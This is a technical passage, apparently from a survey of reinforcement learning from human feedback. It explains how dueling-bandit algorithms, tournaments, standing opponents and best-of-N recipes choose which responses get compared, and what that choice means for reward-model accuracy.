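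The bounds also depend heavily on p. For five options with a Condorcet winner, the full formula gives an upper bound on expected weak regret of about 107 when p is 0.8 and 2,000 when p is 0.6.

Suppose, for example, that the best of five options wins each of its duels with probability 0.8 and has already won the first round. The chance that it ever loses its place is at most about 1 in 3,000. Each challenger stays until it has lost one more duel than it has won, which takes 1/(2 × 0.8 − 1), or about 1.67, duels on average. A round has four challengers, so 100 rounds take about 667 duels. Each challenger meets the best option about 167 times, and no two challengers meet as long as the best option keeps its place.

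The comparisons from these rounds form a star, with each loser compared only with the incumbent. Each loser wins 20 per cent of its duels, so the results can't show how the losers rank against each other, however many rounds follow.

Winner Stays compares some of the weaker options with each other before the best option takes over, but this stage can be short. In a simulation with 50 options, where the better option in a duel won 80 per cent of the time, Chen and Frazier found that the algorithm reached the best option after about 500 duels. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs, so most pairs were still untried.

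### Cycles among the losers

Chen and Frazier also tested their method on four options. Option 1 is the best and beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. The other three have no consistent order, because option 2 beats option 3, option 3 beats option 4, and option 4 beats option 2, also 60 per cent of the time. The algorithm can still find the best option, because it does not need to rank the other three.

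Cycles like this can arise even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose one third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Once the best option is the incumbent, Winner Stays would never reveal the cycle. Each loser wins 40 per cent of its duels with the best option, and the results would look the same if the losers were equally good or if option 2 were better than option 3 and option 3 better than option 4. A reward model trained on these duels would give all three losers the same score.

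Comparing the losers with one another would show the developer that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, because the reward model would predict an even split for each pair while judges would favour one side 60 per cent of the time. The comparisons would still not produce scores that fit the cycle, because three numbers cannot each be higher than the next in a circle. If the losers did have an order, the same comparisons would reveal it.

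### Choosing a leader and a challenger under uncertainty

An algorithm that minimises strong regret must eventually compare the best option with itself. This comparison provides no information, because each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the option is. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes a learner that does this as having effectively stopped gathering information. A reward model would also learn nothing from the comparison, because it always gives both sides the same score.

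After each ordinary round, Chen and Frazier's version of Winner Stays for strong regret runs a block of duels between the current winner and itself, and discards the results. In their experiments, each block is about 10 per cent longer than the last. With five options and p = 0.8, about 95 per cent of the duels around round 50 would pair the winner with itself.

Other algorithms decide before each duel whether they still need information. Relative upper confidence bound (RUCB), by Zoghi and colleagues, calculates an optimistic win rate for every ordered pair of options:

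optimistic win rate of i against j = wins of i over j / n + √(α ln t / n),

where n is the number of duels between i and j, t is the number of duels so far, and α is a setting above 0.5. The second term is large for pairs with few duels. RUCB then chooses the two sides as follows.

1. It lists every option whose optimistic win rate is at least 50 per cent against all the others, and picks one at random as the leader.
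2. It picks as challenger the option with the highest optimistic win rate against the leader. The leader's win rate against itself counts as exactly 50 per cent.

Suppose that after 1,000 duels, with α at 0.51, one option has won 30 of its 100 duels with the leader and another has won 3 of 10. Both have won 30 per cent, but their optimistic win rates are 49 and 89 per cent, so RUCB picks the option with fewer duels. RUCB compares the leader with itself only when every other option's optimistic win rate against the leader is below 50 per cent.

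This rule gives the worst options the fewest duels. In the headache example, with questions first as leader, RUCB would need about 88 duels against advice with warnings by the 10,000th step to keep that option's optimistic win rate below 50 per cent, and about 19 against the misdiagnosis. Zoghi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of duels for any pair other than the best option with itself grows no faster than the logarithm of the total. Going from 10,000 duels to a million raises that limit by half, and almost all the additional duels are between the best option and itself.

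Wu and Liu's double Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of a fixed optimistic bonus. For each pair, it keeps a probability distribution over the true win rate, and this distribution narrows as results come in.

1. It rules out options that, even on optimistic estimates, probably do not beat as many others as the best option does.
2. It draws a possible win rate for every pair. The remaining option that beats the most others in this draw becomes the leader.
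3. It makes a new, independent draw of each option's win rate against the leader. The option with the highest draw becomes the challenger, leaving out any that already clearly beat the leader.

The leader's win rate against itself again counts as 50 per cent, so the leader faces itself whenever all the other draws are below that. An option with few duels has a wide distribution, so its draws are often high enough for it to be selected, while those of an option that has lost many times rarely are. Wu and Liu prove that when there is a Condorcet winner, regret grows in the long run in proportion to K log T, as it does for Winner Stays.

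### Screening every challenger

*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) separates finding the best option from using it later. The method first runs a knockout. With eight options, the starting option plays one opponent. If it keeps winning, it then plays the winner of a match between two others, and finally the winner of a knockout among the remaining four. Each match continues until one side's win rate is clearly above 50 per cent. There are seven matches, and the best option plays three of them if it wins each time.

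To keep weak regret low, the method then tests every challenger against the incumbent. If none appears to beat it, the incumbent stays. Otherwise, the incumbent and the challengers that appear to beat it enter another knockout. The method repeats this screening indefinitely, with a smaller allowed chance of error each time.

Wang and Ding prove that when the closest pair of options has a fixed margin, expected weak regret is proportional to K, even if the losers form cycles. Chen and Frazier's bound for that case is proportional to K². Wang and Ding's proof requires correct results only in matches that involve the best option, and they note that the losers "never need to be ordered correctly".

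Wang and Ding's knockout does compare some losers, and they find that a match between two nearly equal losers can take a very large number of comparisons. In one experiment, they kept the best option's win rate at 80 per cent and made the closest losers more and more alike. Each time the margin between those losers halved, the method needed about 4.6 times as many comparisons. If the learner knows a minimum margin for the best option, Wang and Ding can prevent this by limiting the length of every match, since a wrong result between two losers does no harm.

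The long matches would be useful for training a reward model, because comparisons between evenly matched responses are the most informative and the policy may produce either of two poor answers. The time limit shortens the search by removing some of this evidence.

### When only the best option matters

Ignoring the order of the losers is efficient if a developer only wants to find the best option. Suppose a company wants to release the best of 30 versions of a chatbot. There are 435 pairs, but only 29 include the best version. If the company compared every pair equally often, 93 per cent of the judgements would be between versions it will not release.

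Saturation also helps here. If the questions-first response is the incumbent with a large lead, it needs about 2.2 duels on average to remove the advice with warnings and barely more than one to remove the misdiagnosis. The search can drop the misdiagnosis whether it is 5 points worse or 7.

Even so, comparisons between losers can sometimes speed up the search. In *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) note that a learner can rule out an option by showing that it loses to just one other option, which need not be the best. The number of duels needed to show this grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance of the win rate from 50 per cent. If the best option beats a loser 51 per cent of the time but another loser beats it 90 per cent of the time, the second match-up needs about 1,600 times fewer duels. Finding such an opponent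 also takes duels, and Saad and colleagues prove how this limits the overall reduction.

The saving disappears when the best option is also every loser's strongest opponent. Duels with the winner alone are then as efficient as any method, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Strong stochastic transitivity and the Bradley–Terry model both guarantee this condition. Reward models usually assume Bradley–Terry, which supports concentrating comparisons on the winner when the goal is to find it. But when the winner is far ahead, its win rates against the losers are all close to 1, so the gaps between losers are hard to estimate from those duels.

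Busa-Fekete and colleagues also review dueling-bandit algorithms that return the best few options or a complete ranking, rather than just the best one. These algorithms have to compare options that Winner Stays would ignore.

### Fresh responses instead of a fixed list

All these algorithms need to compare the same options repeatedly. Busa-Fekete and colleagues define the dueling-bandit problem with a fixed set of options, and Kolpaczki and colleagues keep it fixed even when preferences change over time. In the worked example, each losing option came back 100 times.

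Language-model training, by contrast, normally generates a new group of responses for each request, so a losing response does not return in a later round. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a language model to carry out tasks such as planning a trip. For each request, the current policy makes a new group of attempts, a judge model compares them in a tournament, and the results determine how the policy changes. *ArenaFlow* (2026) describes a similar method that also generates a new group for each request.

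Without later rounds, a response that loses a comparison by mistake cannot return. Suppose a developer puts five responses in random order, keeps the winner of each comparison and asks for one judgement per pair. If the best response has a 0.8 probability of winning each of its comparisons, it finishes as the winner only 55 per cent of the time, or 13 per cent with 30 responses. The guarantees for Winner Stays do not apply to this procedure, because they depend on the best option getting further chances after a loss.

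A single pass includes more comparisons between losers than the later rounds of Winner Stays, since the best response may come late in the order. But the incumbent quickly becomes a fairly good response, and poor responses are then compared only with good ones. With 30 responses and a judge who always picks the better one, a single pass has 29 comparisons, and on average only 0.4 of them are between two responses from the worse half. If the developer picked 29 pairs at random, the average would be 7.

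Individual responses do not return, but the same kinds of behaviour recur across prompts, and a reward model can combine the evidence about them through shared features. If the candidate pool for a prompt is poor, a refusal may be the incumbent and be compared with a misdiagnosis. Gaps in the comparisons persist most when the same kinds of answer lose on nearly every prompt. The rule then does not compare poor answers with each other, and adding prompts mainly adds more comparisons between good and bad answers.

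A developer can also replace the counters with a reward model's estimates, as in several of the schemes that Melikidze and colleagues tested. The estimates cover new responses, but if the model underrates a kind of answer, judges may never see it.

Zhang and colleagues tested how the choice of tournament affects training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on travel planning with groups of eight attempts. The model produced one attempt in each group, the anchor, by choosing its most likely next word at every step. The table shows how often judge models preferred each trained model's output to a baseline answer, averaged over five kinds of task. The model scored 16.4 per cent before training.

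| Tournament | How it chooses pairs | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-based | Every other attempt meets the anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | Attempts with similar records meet | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | An attempt leaves after two losses | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | Comparisons with the anchor set the seeding for a knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | Every pair meets | 28 | 32.9% |

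Zhang and colleagues say the anchor-based tournament was weak because it failed to separate attempts that never met one another. It also used the fewest comparisons, so having less data may explain part of its disadvantage. The choice of pairs probably mattered too. The Swiss tournament used almost twice as many comparisons as the anchor-based one and did only slightly better, and seeded single elimination beat double elimination with the same number. The 0.4-point gap between seeded single elimination and round-robin is too small to show much, especially since seeded single elimination did better on two of the five kinds of task.

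The experiment shows why finding the best response may not be enough for training. Zhang and colleagues give the top-ranked attempt a reward of 1, the bottom one 0, and the others evenly spaced values in between. If a tournament picks the right winner but puts the second- and seventh-best attempts in the wrong order, the policy receives the wrong reward for both. However, the experiment did not include a winner-stays tournament, and it trained the policy directly on rankings without fitting a reward model.

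*WATERFALL* (2026), which uses tournaments to select among candidates while training game-playing agents, judges tournaments in a similar way. It compares different designs on the same fixed candidates and checks whether each picks the same champion as a round-robin. It also measures how well each design identifies the top three, because the champion's quality alone does not show how well a tournament ranked the rest.

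## Comparing every newcomer with a standing opponent

In a tournament for a single prompt, the incumbent stays only until the tournament ends. Other training methods keep an opponent for many rounds and compare every newcomer with it. Some replace the opponent whenever a newcomer wins, while others never replace it.

### Ranking each demonstration against the best so far

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wanted to train robots that work in swarms. An expert cannot easily write a reward function for one robot when the desired behaviour is that of the whole swarm, and may not be able to demonstrate that behaviour either. But the expert can watch two runs and say which is better. The researchers' earlier method, preference-based policy learning, uses these judgements in a loop.

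1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert says whether this demonstration is better than the best one so far.
3. The robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and uses the model to choose the next policy.

This is a winner-stays scheme in which every challenger is new. The preference model scores each demonstration as w·u, where u lists the share of time the robot spent in each "sensorimotor state" (a cluster of similar sensor and motor readings) and w lists the weight of each state. The method finds the smallest weights that score each winner at least one point above the loser, with a penalty for each comparison where the weights miss that margin.

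Akrour and colleagues say that their main goal is a competent policy and that "learning an accurate policy return is but a means" to it. The policy return is the learned score. A developer who fits a reward model, by contrast, wants accurate scores.

Their newer algorithm, APRIL, chooses challengers with this priority in mind. Many different weights fit the verdicts collected so far, and APRIL considers all of them by using a criterion from research on recommender systems, the expected utility of selection (EUS). For a challenger u and an incumbent u*,

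EUS(u) = the average of max(w·u, w·u*) over all weights w that fit the verdicts.

The criterion uses a maximum because the expert keeps the better of the two demonstrations. It therefore estimates how good the incumbent will be after the comparison. Suppose the incumbent is known to be worth 2 points and there are three challengers.

| Challenger | Possible scores, equally likely | Average score | EUS |
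|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2.1 only | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Risky | 0 or 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Poor | −8 or 1 | −3.5 | 2.0 |

The criterion picks the risky challenger, because a bad result would lose nothing while a good one would add 3 points. The poor challenger has the most uncertain score but the lowest EUS, since the incumbent would remain the best either way. Giving it a low priority makes sense when searching for a good policy, but a reward model that will later have to score the poor behaviour would benefit a lot from learning whether it is worth −8 or 1.

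Averaging over all the weights takes too much computation, so APRIL fits the weights twice, once as if the challenger had won and once as if it had lost. It then combines the two results, giving more influence to whichever outcome fits the earlier verdicts better.

### Behaviour that is missing from the archive

A robot discovers new sensorimotor states as it tries new policies. If a state appears in no demonstration in the archive, the verdicts provide no evidence about it, and choosing the smallest weights that fit the verdicts sets its weight to zero. Akrour and colleagues point out that the learned score therefore does not reward the robot for discovering new states.

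A weight of zero is not always neutral. In the mountain car, a standard exercise and one of their test problems, a policy must drive a car to the top of a hill. The run ends at the top, so the goal never appears in the description of a run, and suitable weights are negative for all the states that do appear. An unvisited state with a weight of zero would then look better than every state the car has visited. If the other weights were mostly positive, the same zero would make the state look bad.

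APRIL's two fits reduce this problem. If only the challenger visited a new state, the fit that assumes a win gives that state a positive weight, and the fit that assumes a loss gives it a negative one. A loss would leave the incumbent in place, so the possible gain outweighs the possible harm, and new behaviour becomes worth trying. But this helps only if the search proposes a policy that reaches the new state.

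### Results on two simulated tasks

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on the mountain car task and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which a policy sets the drug dose over 12 months. A simulated expert preferred the car that reached the top soonest, or came closest to it, and the treatment that ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity. The researchers averaged their results over 101 runs.

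The APRIL paper compares its method with inverse reinforcement learning, which begins with a complete demonstration by an expert. That method found the best policy in its second iteration on the cancer task and after seven iterations on average on the mountain car. APRIL caught up after 15 iterations on both tasks, with only one verdict per iteration. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, did not catch up on either task. Fifteen verdicts are very few for neural networks with 37 adjustable parameters on the mountain car and 397 on the cancer task.

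The simulated experts never made mistakes, and Akrour and colleagues left the effect of noisy rankings to later work. They also measured the quality of the best policy, not the accuracy of the learned score on other behaviour. The experiments therefore support winner-stays comparisons as a way to find a good policy quickly, but they don't test whether the learned score would be safe to optimise further.

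### One fixed trajectory for every comparison

APRIL's incumbent improves during the search, whereas *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses a fixed opponent. It proves that many reinforcement learning algorithms designed for numerical rewards can learn from comparisons if an interface converts the verdicts into rewards. The interface works on trajectories, which are records of everything a policy did in one run.

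1. It runs a random policy once and keeps the trajectory as the permanent opponent.
2. It keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the verdicts so far.
3. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, the interface checks whether these functions nearly agree on the trajectory's distance from the opponent. If they do, it returns that distance without consulting the judge.
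4. If they disagree, the judge compares the trajectory with the opponent many times. The interface converts the win rate into a reward difference and discards the functions that no longer fit.

Comparing every trajectory with the same opponent puts all the rewards on one scale, with the opponent at zero, so an existing algorithm can use them without modification. The number of judgements depends on how complicated the reward function is and how accurate the rewards must be, but does not rise with the number of trajectories the algorithm tries. Wang and colleagues contrast this with fitting a complete reward model first, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. They argue that without a good existing dataset, collecting the behaviour for such a model is at least as hard as the reinforcement learning problem itself.

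The disadvantage is that a random policy usually produces a poor opponent. In Wang and colleagues' proof, the number of judgements grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward differences into win probabilities. They also prove that the best policy may be impossible to identify if the slope can be zero.

A judge who always picks the better trajectory is an example of zero slope. With this judge, comparisons with a fixed opponent would show only whether each trajectory is better or worse than that opponent. Comparing every pair would give the order of the trajectories but not the size of the gaps between them. Without the sizes, a developer could not decide between a policy that always gives a fair result and one that gives an excellent result half the time and a terrible one otherwise.

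### Why the cost grows exponentially

A similar difficulty arises in online RLHF, where developers collect new comparisons while they train the policy. It affects methods that draw one of the two responses from the reference model, a practice that Chen and colleagues criticise.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the slope σ′(z) of the win probability p at a reward gap of z is p(1 − p), the same quantity that measures the information in a comparison. It equals e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))², which is close to e^(−z) when the gap is large. An error in the measured win rate produces an error in the estimated reward of roughly

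error in reward ≈ error in win rate / σ′(z).

For evenly matched responses, the slope of the win rate with respect to the reward gap is 0.25, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the win rate changes the estimated reward by 0.004 points. At a reward gap of 5 points, the slope is about 0.0066, and the same error changes the estimate by about 0.15 points.

Suppose a developer wants to tell apart two challengers that are 5 and 6 points better than the opponent. They win 99.33 and 99.75 per cent of their comparisons. If p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates, the number of comparisons each challenger needs for the difference to equal two standard errors is

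n = 4 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

or about 2,050. In that many comparisons, the opponent would beat the weaker challenger about 14 times and the stronger one about 5 times. The developer's evidence about which challenger is better comes entirely from the difference between these two small counts. If the opponent were level with the weaker challenger, the win rates would be 50 and 73 per cent, and about 33 comparisons of each would be enough.

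| Opponent's distance below the weaker challenger | Win rates of the two challengers | Comparisons needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% and 73.1% | 33 |
| 2 points | 88.1% and 95.3% | 117 |
| 5 points | 99.33% and 99.75% | 2,050 |
| 8 points | 99.966% and 99.988% | 40,800 |
| 10 points | 99.995% and 99.998% | 302,000 |

Once the reward gap is large, each additional point multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 2.7. The bound from Wang and colleagues grows even faster, roughly as e^(2R) for a reward range of R, because it does not account for the lower variance of one-sided comparisons.

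Chen and colleagues argue that large reward ranges are common in practice because one answer can be overwhelmingly better than another. For example, a question may have only one correct solution. They write that all earlier guarantees for online RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model grow exponentially with the reward range.

### Replacing the opponent at intervals

Their own method, SE-POPO, avoids this growth by replacing the opponent from time to time.

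1. The reference model serves as the first opponent.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, the current policy and the opponent each write a response, the judge picks the better one, and the method updates the policy.
3. A random mixture of the policies from those rounds becomes the next opponent, and training starts again from the reference model.
4. The method repeats this for about as many intervals as there are points in the reward range, then returns the final policy.

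The update in step 2 uses direct preference optimisation plus an exploration bonus. Earlier methods based the bonus on estimated rewards, which encouraged the policy to try responses whose rewards might be very high. SE-POPO bases the bonus on the estimated chance of beating the current opponent.

Chen and colleagues first prove that the policy's win rate against the opponent approaches its maximum at a speed that does not depend on the reward range. If the opponent is very poor, that maximum is close to 100 per cent. A policy within 20 percentage points of it would win about 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 1.4 points if all the gaps are equal. Making that policy the new opponent therefore raises the starting reward by more than a point.

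After enough intervals, the opponent is good enough that win rates are informative about rewards again. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response is at most one point better than the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is no more than 20R times its shortfall in win rate. This factor grows linearly with the reward range R rather than exponentially.

The table of comparisons gives a rough idea of the saving. Telling apart two challengers 10 and 11 points above a fixed opponent takes about 302,000 comparisons of each. If an opponent were available at every point along the way, each step would take about 33 comparisons of each challenger, or 330 for ten steps. In real training, however, each better opponent must first be found.

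SE-POPO is guaranteed to find a policy within ε of the best using a number of samples proportional to dR⁷/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. Ignoring constants as well, R⁷ is smaller than e^(2R) only when the reward range R exceeds about 6.6 points, so the theorem alone does not establish an advantage on tasks with modest reward differences. The main proof also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features and that the best policy is not too far from the reference model.

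### How much the opponent mattered in experiments

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. They compared SE-POPO with iterative direct preference optimisation (DPO), which relies on the policy's randomness for exploration, and with XPO, which adds a reward-based bonus. The table shows the results after the third round. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a public benchmark with a different judge, and its score here is corrected for length.

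| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | Average reward on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 score | Average response length on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | −2.33 | 36.1 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | −2.09 | 38.2 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | −2.03 | 40.1 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO scored highest on each measure of quality, but it led XPO by only 0.3 percentage points on held-out prompts. Its largest lead was on AlpacaEval 2.0, which Chen and colleagues consider a less useful test because the judge is not the one used in training. They attribute SE-POPO's longer responses partly to a simplification in the version they ran. The bonus in that version lowers the probability of the opponent's responses without the full method's balancing term, which encourages the model to write longer responses.

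These results can't show how much the choice of opponent contributed, because SE-POPO also uses a different bonus. Chen and colleagues isolated the opponent's effect better in a separate experiment, running iterative DPO with either both responses drawn from the latest policy or one drawn from the initial model. After the second round, the win rates against the initial model were almost equal, at 86.95 and 86.83 per cent, but the average reward was higher when both responses came from the latest policy, at −3.35 compared with −4.09.

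After the third round, the win rate was 91.2 per cent when both responses came from the latest policy and 89.4 per cent when one came from the initial model. The paper lists average rewards of −2.63 and −0.02 respectively, but these figures appear to be swapped. Its main results give −0.02 for iterative DPO with the same kind of test, and Chen and colleagues write that rewards changed little between rounds when one response came from the initial model. If the figures are exchanged, the average reward rose in the third round by 3.3 points with both responses from the latest policy and by 1.5 points with one from the initial model.

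Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to saturation, which is probably only part of the explanation. If the gap were the same on every prompt, a comparison at a win rate of 87 per cent would still carry almost half the information of an even one. The gap may vary, however, and the result may have been nearly certain on many prompts. Drawing half the responses from the initial model also leaves fewer examples of the latest policy's writing in the data, which could slow training even without saturation.

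Comparing policies only with the initial model can also be misleading in evaluation. A developer who measured progress this way would have seen the two versions' win rates differ by less than two percentage points.

### Which reward differences stay uncertain

Drawing both responses from the current policy avoids a weak opponent, but *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that the best response may never be sampled if the policy rarely writes it.

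Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that an exploration bonus can make this worse. They analyse VPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and favours optimistic reward estimates, measured relative to a baseline. Suppose the only possible responses are A, B and C. Response A has a reward of 1 and is also the baseline, while B and C have rewards of 0.

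If the first comparison is between B and C, the data provide no evidence of how far either is from A. The optimistic estimate then puts A at the bottom of the allowed range and B or C at the top. The next policy almost never produces A, so the judge compares B with C again. The policy favours B and C because their distance from A is uncertain, but comparing them with each other doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

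Li and Yan prove that, with at least 16 per cent probability, the policy stays at least half a point below the best achievable objective for ½e^(r/β) rounds. Here r is the allowed reward range and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If r/β is 10, this is about 11,000 rounds.

One remedy is to draw the second response from the baseline, but a fixed baseline brings back saturation. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference model almost always writes a response with a reward of 0, while two better responses have rewards of r and r − 2. Both beat the poor response nearly every time. After a run of wins, the optimistic estimate gives them the same reward, although the better of the two would win a direct comparison 88 per cent of the time. If rewards span 10 points and the reference model writes the better responses rarely enough, this tie can also last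 for about 11,000 rounds. The proven probability of such a failure is only 1 in 64 and the proven loss is small, so the result shows that the problem can persist but doesn't show that it is typical.

To solve this, Li and Yan compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and they measure optimism relative to the previous policy as well. The comparisons then concern the same differences that guide exploration, and the opponent improves along with the policy. They prove that regret grows only polynomially with the reward range, but their proof covers a fixed list of responses with no prompts. The protection also has a drawback when β is above zero, because their regret bound then grows faster than the usual square root of the number of rounds.

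Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep an opponent for a set number of rounds and then replace it with the current policy. Their method, DEPO, adds a bonus for pairs whose feature differences are poorly represented in past comparisons. If ψ is the difference between two responses' features, the bonus is proportional to

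√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), where V is a small constant matrix plus the sum of ψψᵀ over past comparisons.

This directs the search towards differences that judges have not yet seen. However, V gives a saturated comparison as much weight as an even one. In the theory, a multiplier that can grow exponentially with the reward range compensates for this. The practical version instead uses a multiplier based on the typical size of past bonuses, which removes the correction.

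### A stable yardstick or an informative opponent

A fixed opponent connects every response to every other through at most two comparisons, and results against it from different months are directly comparable if the judge stays the same. When the opponent changes, a developer has to estimate total progress by adding the gaps between successive opponents, and the errors in those gaps accumulate.

Suppose a developer has a fixed number of comparisons to estimate how much better a new response is than the original opponent. They can compare the two directly, or they can use half the comparisons to compare the new response with one midway between them in quality, and the other half to compare that midway response with the opponent. The better choice depends on the size of the gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the variances are as follows.

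- At a gap of 2 points, the direct route needs less than half as many comparisons for the same precision.
- At about 3.3 points, when the newcomer wins 96.5 per cent of the time, the two routes are equal.
- At 6 points, the route through the halfway response needs less than a quarter as many.

A fixed opponent is therefore a reasonable yardstick until newcomers beat it in all but a few per cent of comparisons. If the aim is to rank the newcomers against each other, it is worth replacing the opponent earlier, because even one 2 points below them raises the number of comparisons each newcomer needs from 33 to 117.

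Replacing the opponent with a stronger one improves precision near the top of the range but reduces it near the bottom. In the headache example, the refusal would be a usable opponent for the three helpful answers, since the best of them is only 3 points above it. If the answer that asks questions first became the opponent, the reward model could separate the best answers with fewer comparisons. But that answer would beat the misdiagnosis, 7 points below it, almost every time, so comparing the two would give little information about how much worse the misdiagnosis is.

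This matters less for SE-POPO, which aims to produce a good policy, than for a developer who wants a reward model that still recognises bad answers. That developer could keep the verdicts from comparisons with earlier opponents in the training data, or use a weak opponent in some new comparisons. Keeping early verdicts requires no new comparisons, but they cover only the bad answers that earlier policies wrote. If a later policy made a new kind of mistake, the developer would need new comparisons between its answers and others of similar quality.

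## Picking the best of a batch

Most language-model projects generate several responses to each prompt and look for the best, rather than keeping an incumbent from one round to the next. This is often called "best of N", but the name covers three practices that produce different data. In the first, a judge reads the batch and picks one winner. In the second, a judge ranks or scores the whole batch, so developers can train on every pair. In the third, developers use an existing reward model's scores to choose which responses to show a judge, or which to add to the training data without a judge.

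### One winner or a full ranking

In early experiments at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four texts at a time and asked for the best one. They used four because a labeller then reads the prompt once for several responses. Their loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four options:

loss = −log (e^r(winner) / the sum of e^r over all four responses).

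The label records which response won, but not how the other three compare. For example, when a judge chooses among the four headache answers other than the misdiagnosis, this formula gives a 64 per cent chance of picking the answer that starts with questions, 24 per cent for advice with warnings, 9 per cent for plain advice and 3 per cent for the refusal. Only the 12 per cent of choices that go to plain advice or the refusal help to show which of those two is better, so estimating the gap between them takes about eight times as many four-way choices as direct comparisons.

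The winning response is also only the best in its batch. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts by the untrained model, 6 were accurate. At that rate, if each summary's accuracy were independent of the others', 41 per cent of batches of four would contain no accurate summary and another 41 per cent would contain exactly one. Copying sentences from the post was the easiest way to be accurate, and the trained model copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time. Poor batches don't fully explain the copying, because labellers preferred the trained model's summaries even to human-written ones. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying because it was a quick check to make.

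A full ranking also compares the losing responses with each other. InstructGPT's labellers provided such rankings, but the 36 pairs from nine ranked responses are not independent evidence, since each response appears in eight of them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. OpenAI then processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses, so a prompt with nine responses has no more weight than one with four. The network also processes each response only once, instead of once for every pair it appears in.

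In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced the human judge with GPT-4. For each of 63,967 prompts, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, and GPT-4 scored the four answers side by side for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They trained their reward model on 340,025 pairs from these scores, or about 5.3 of the six possible pairs per prompt, and ties probably explain most of the missing pairs. Because GPT-4 gave scores and not just a ranking, the loss could also include a larger margin for answers whose scores were further apart.

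### From six pairs to one

UltraFeedback's name is now attached to a pairing rule that was not used to train its own reward model. For *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a chat model on the same answers by direct preference optimisation (DPO). They kept one pair per prompt, matching the top-scoring answer with a random one of the other three. They picked at random, rather than always using the lowest-scoring answer, to keep the data diverse and make the task harder. This reduced version has 61,100 training pairs, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes it as data for reward models as well as for DPO.

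Later open recipes are similar. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe for Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models. Strong models answered 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scored the answers, and the developers paired the top answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one.

| Project | Responses per prompt | What the judge does | What enters training |
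|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | Picks the best | One four-way choice |
| InstructGPT | 4 to 9 | Ranks all | Every pair |
| Cui and colleagues | 4 | Scores all | About 5.3 of 6 pairs |
| Tunstall and colleagues | 4 | Scores all | Best against a random other |
| Tülu 3 | Several | Scores all | Best against a lower-scoring one |

Choosing the losing answer at random has an advantage for reward models that Tunstall and colleagues don't mention. Suppose a judge ranks the same four headache answers many times by repeatedly picking the best one left, with the error that the formula above implies. In best-against-random pairs, advice with warnings beats plain advice 2.7 times as often as it loses to it, which matches the true gap of 1 point. In best-against-worst pairs, the ratio is 6.5, which corresponds to a gap of 1.9 points. A judge rarely makes errors large enough to put the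 better answer last and the worse one first, so keeping only the ends of each ranking hides most of the judge's uncertainty. Judging the selected pair again would remove this bias, but recipes that reuse the original scores don't do this.

### What the extremes leave out

Suppose the quality of the responses to a prompt follows a bell curve. The best of 4 is then on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above. The table shows what happens when developers pair the best response with the worst. Its last column assumes that one standard deviation equals one point of reward.

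| Batch size | Average gap between best and worst | Responses left out | Share of compared responses within 1 standard deviation of the mean | Information about the main feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0 | 68% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 2 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 14 | 6% | 0.34 |
| 200 | 5.49 | 198 | Almost none | 0.12 |

Comparing only the best and worst of 16 responses leaves out the other 14, and 119 of the 120 possible pairs. Responses within one standard deviation of the mean make up 68 per cent of the policy's responses but only 6 per cent of those the judge compares.

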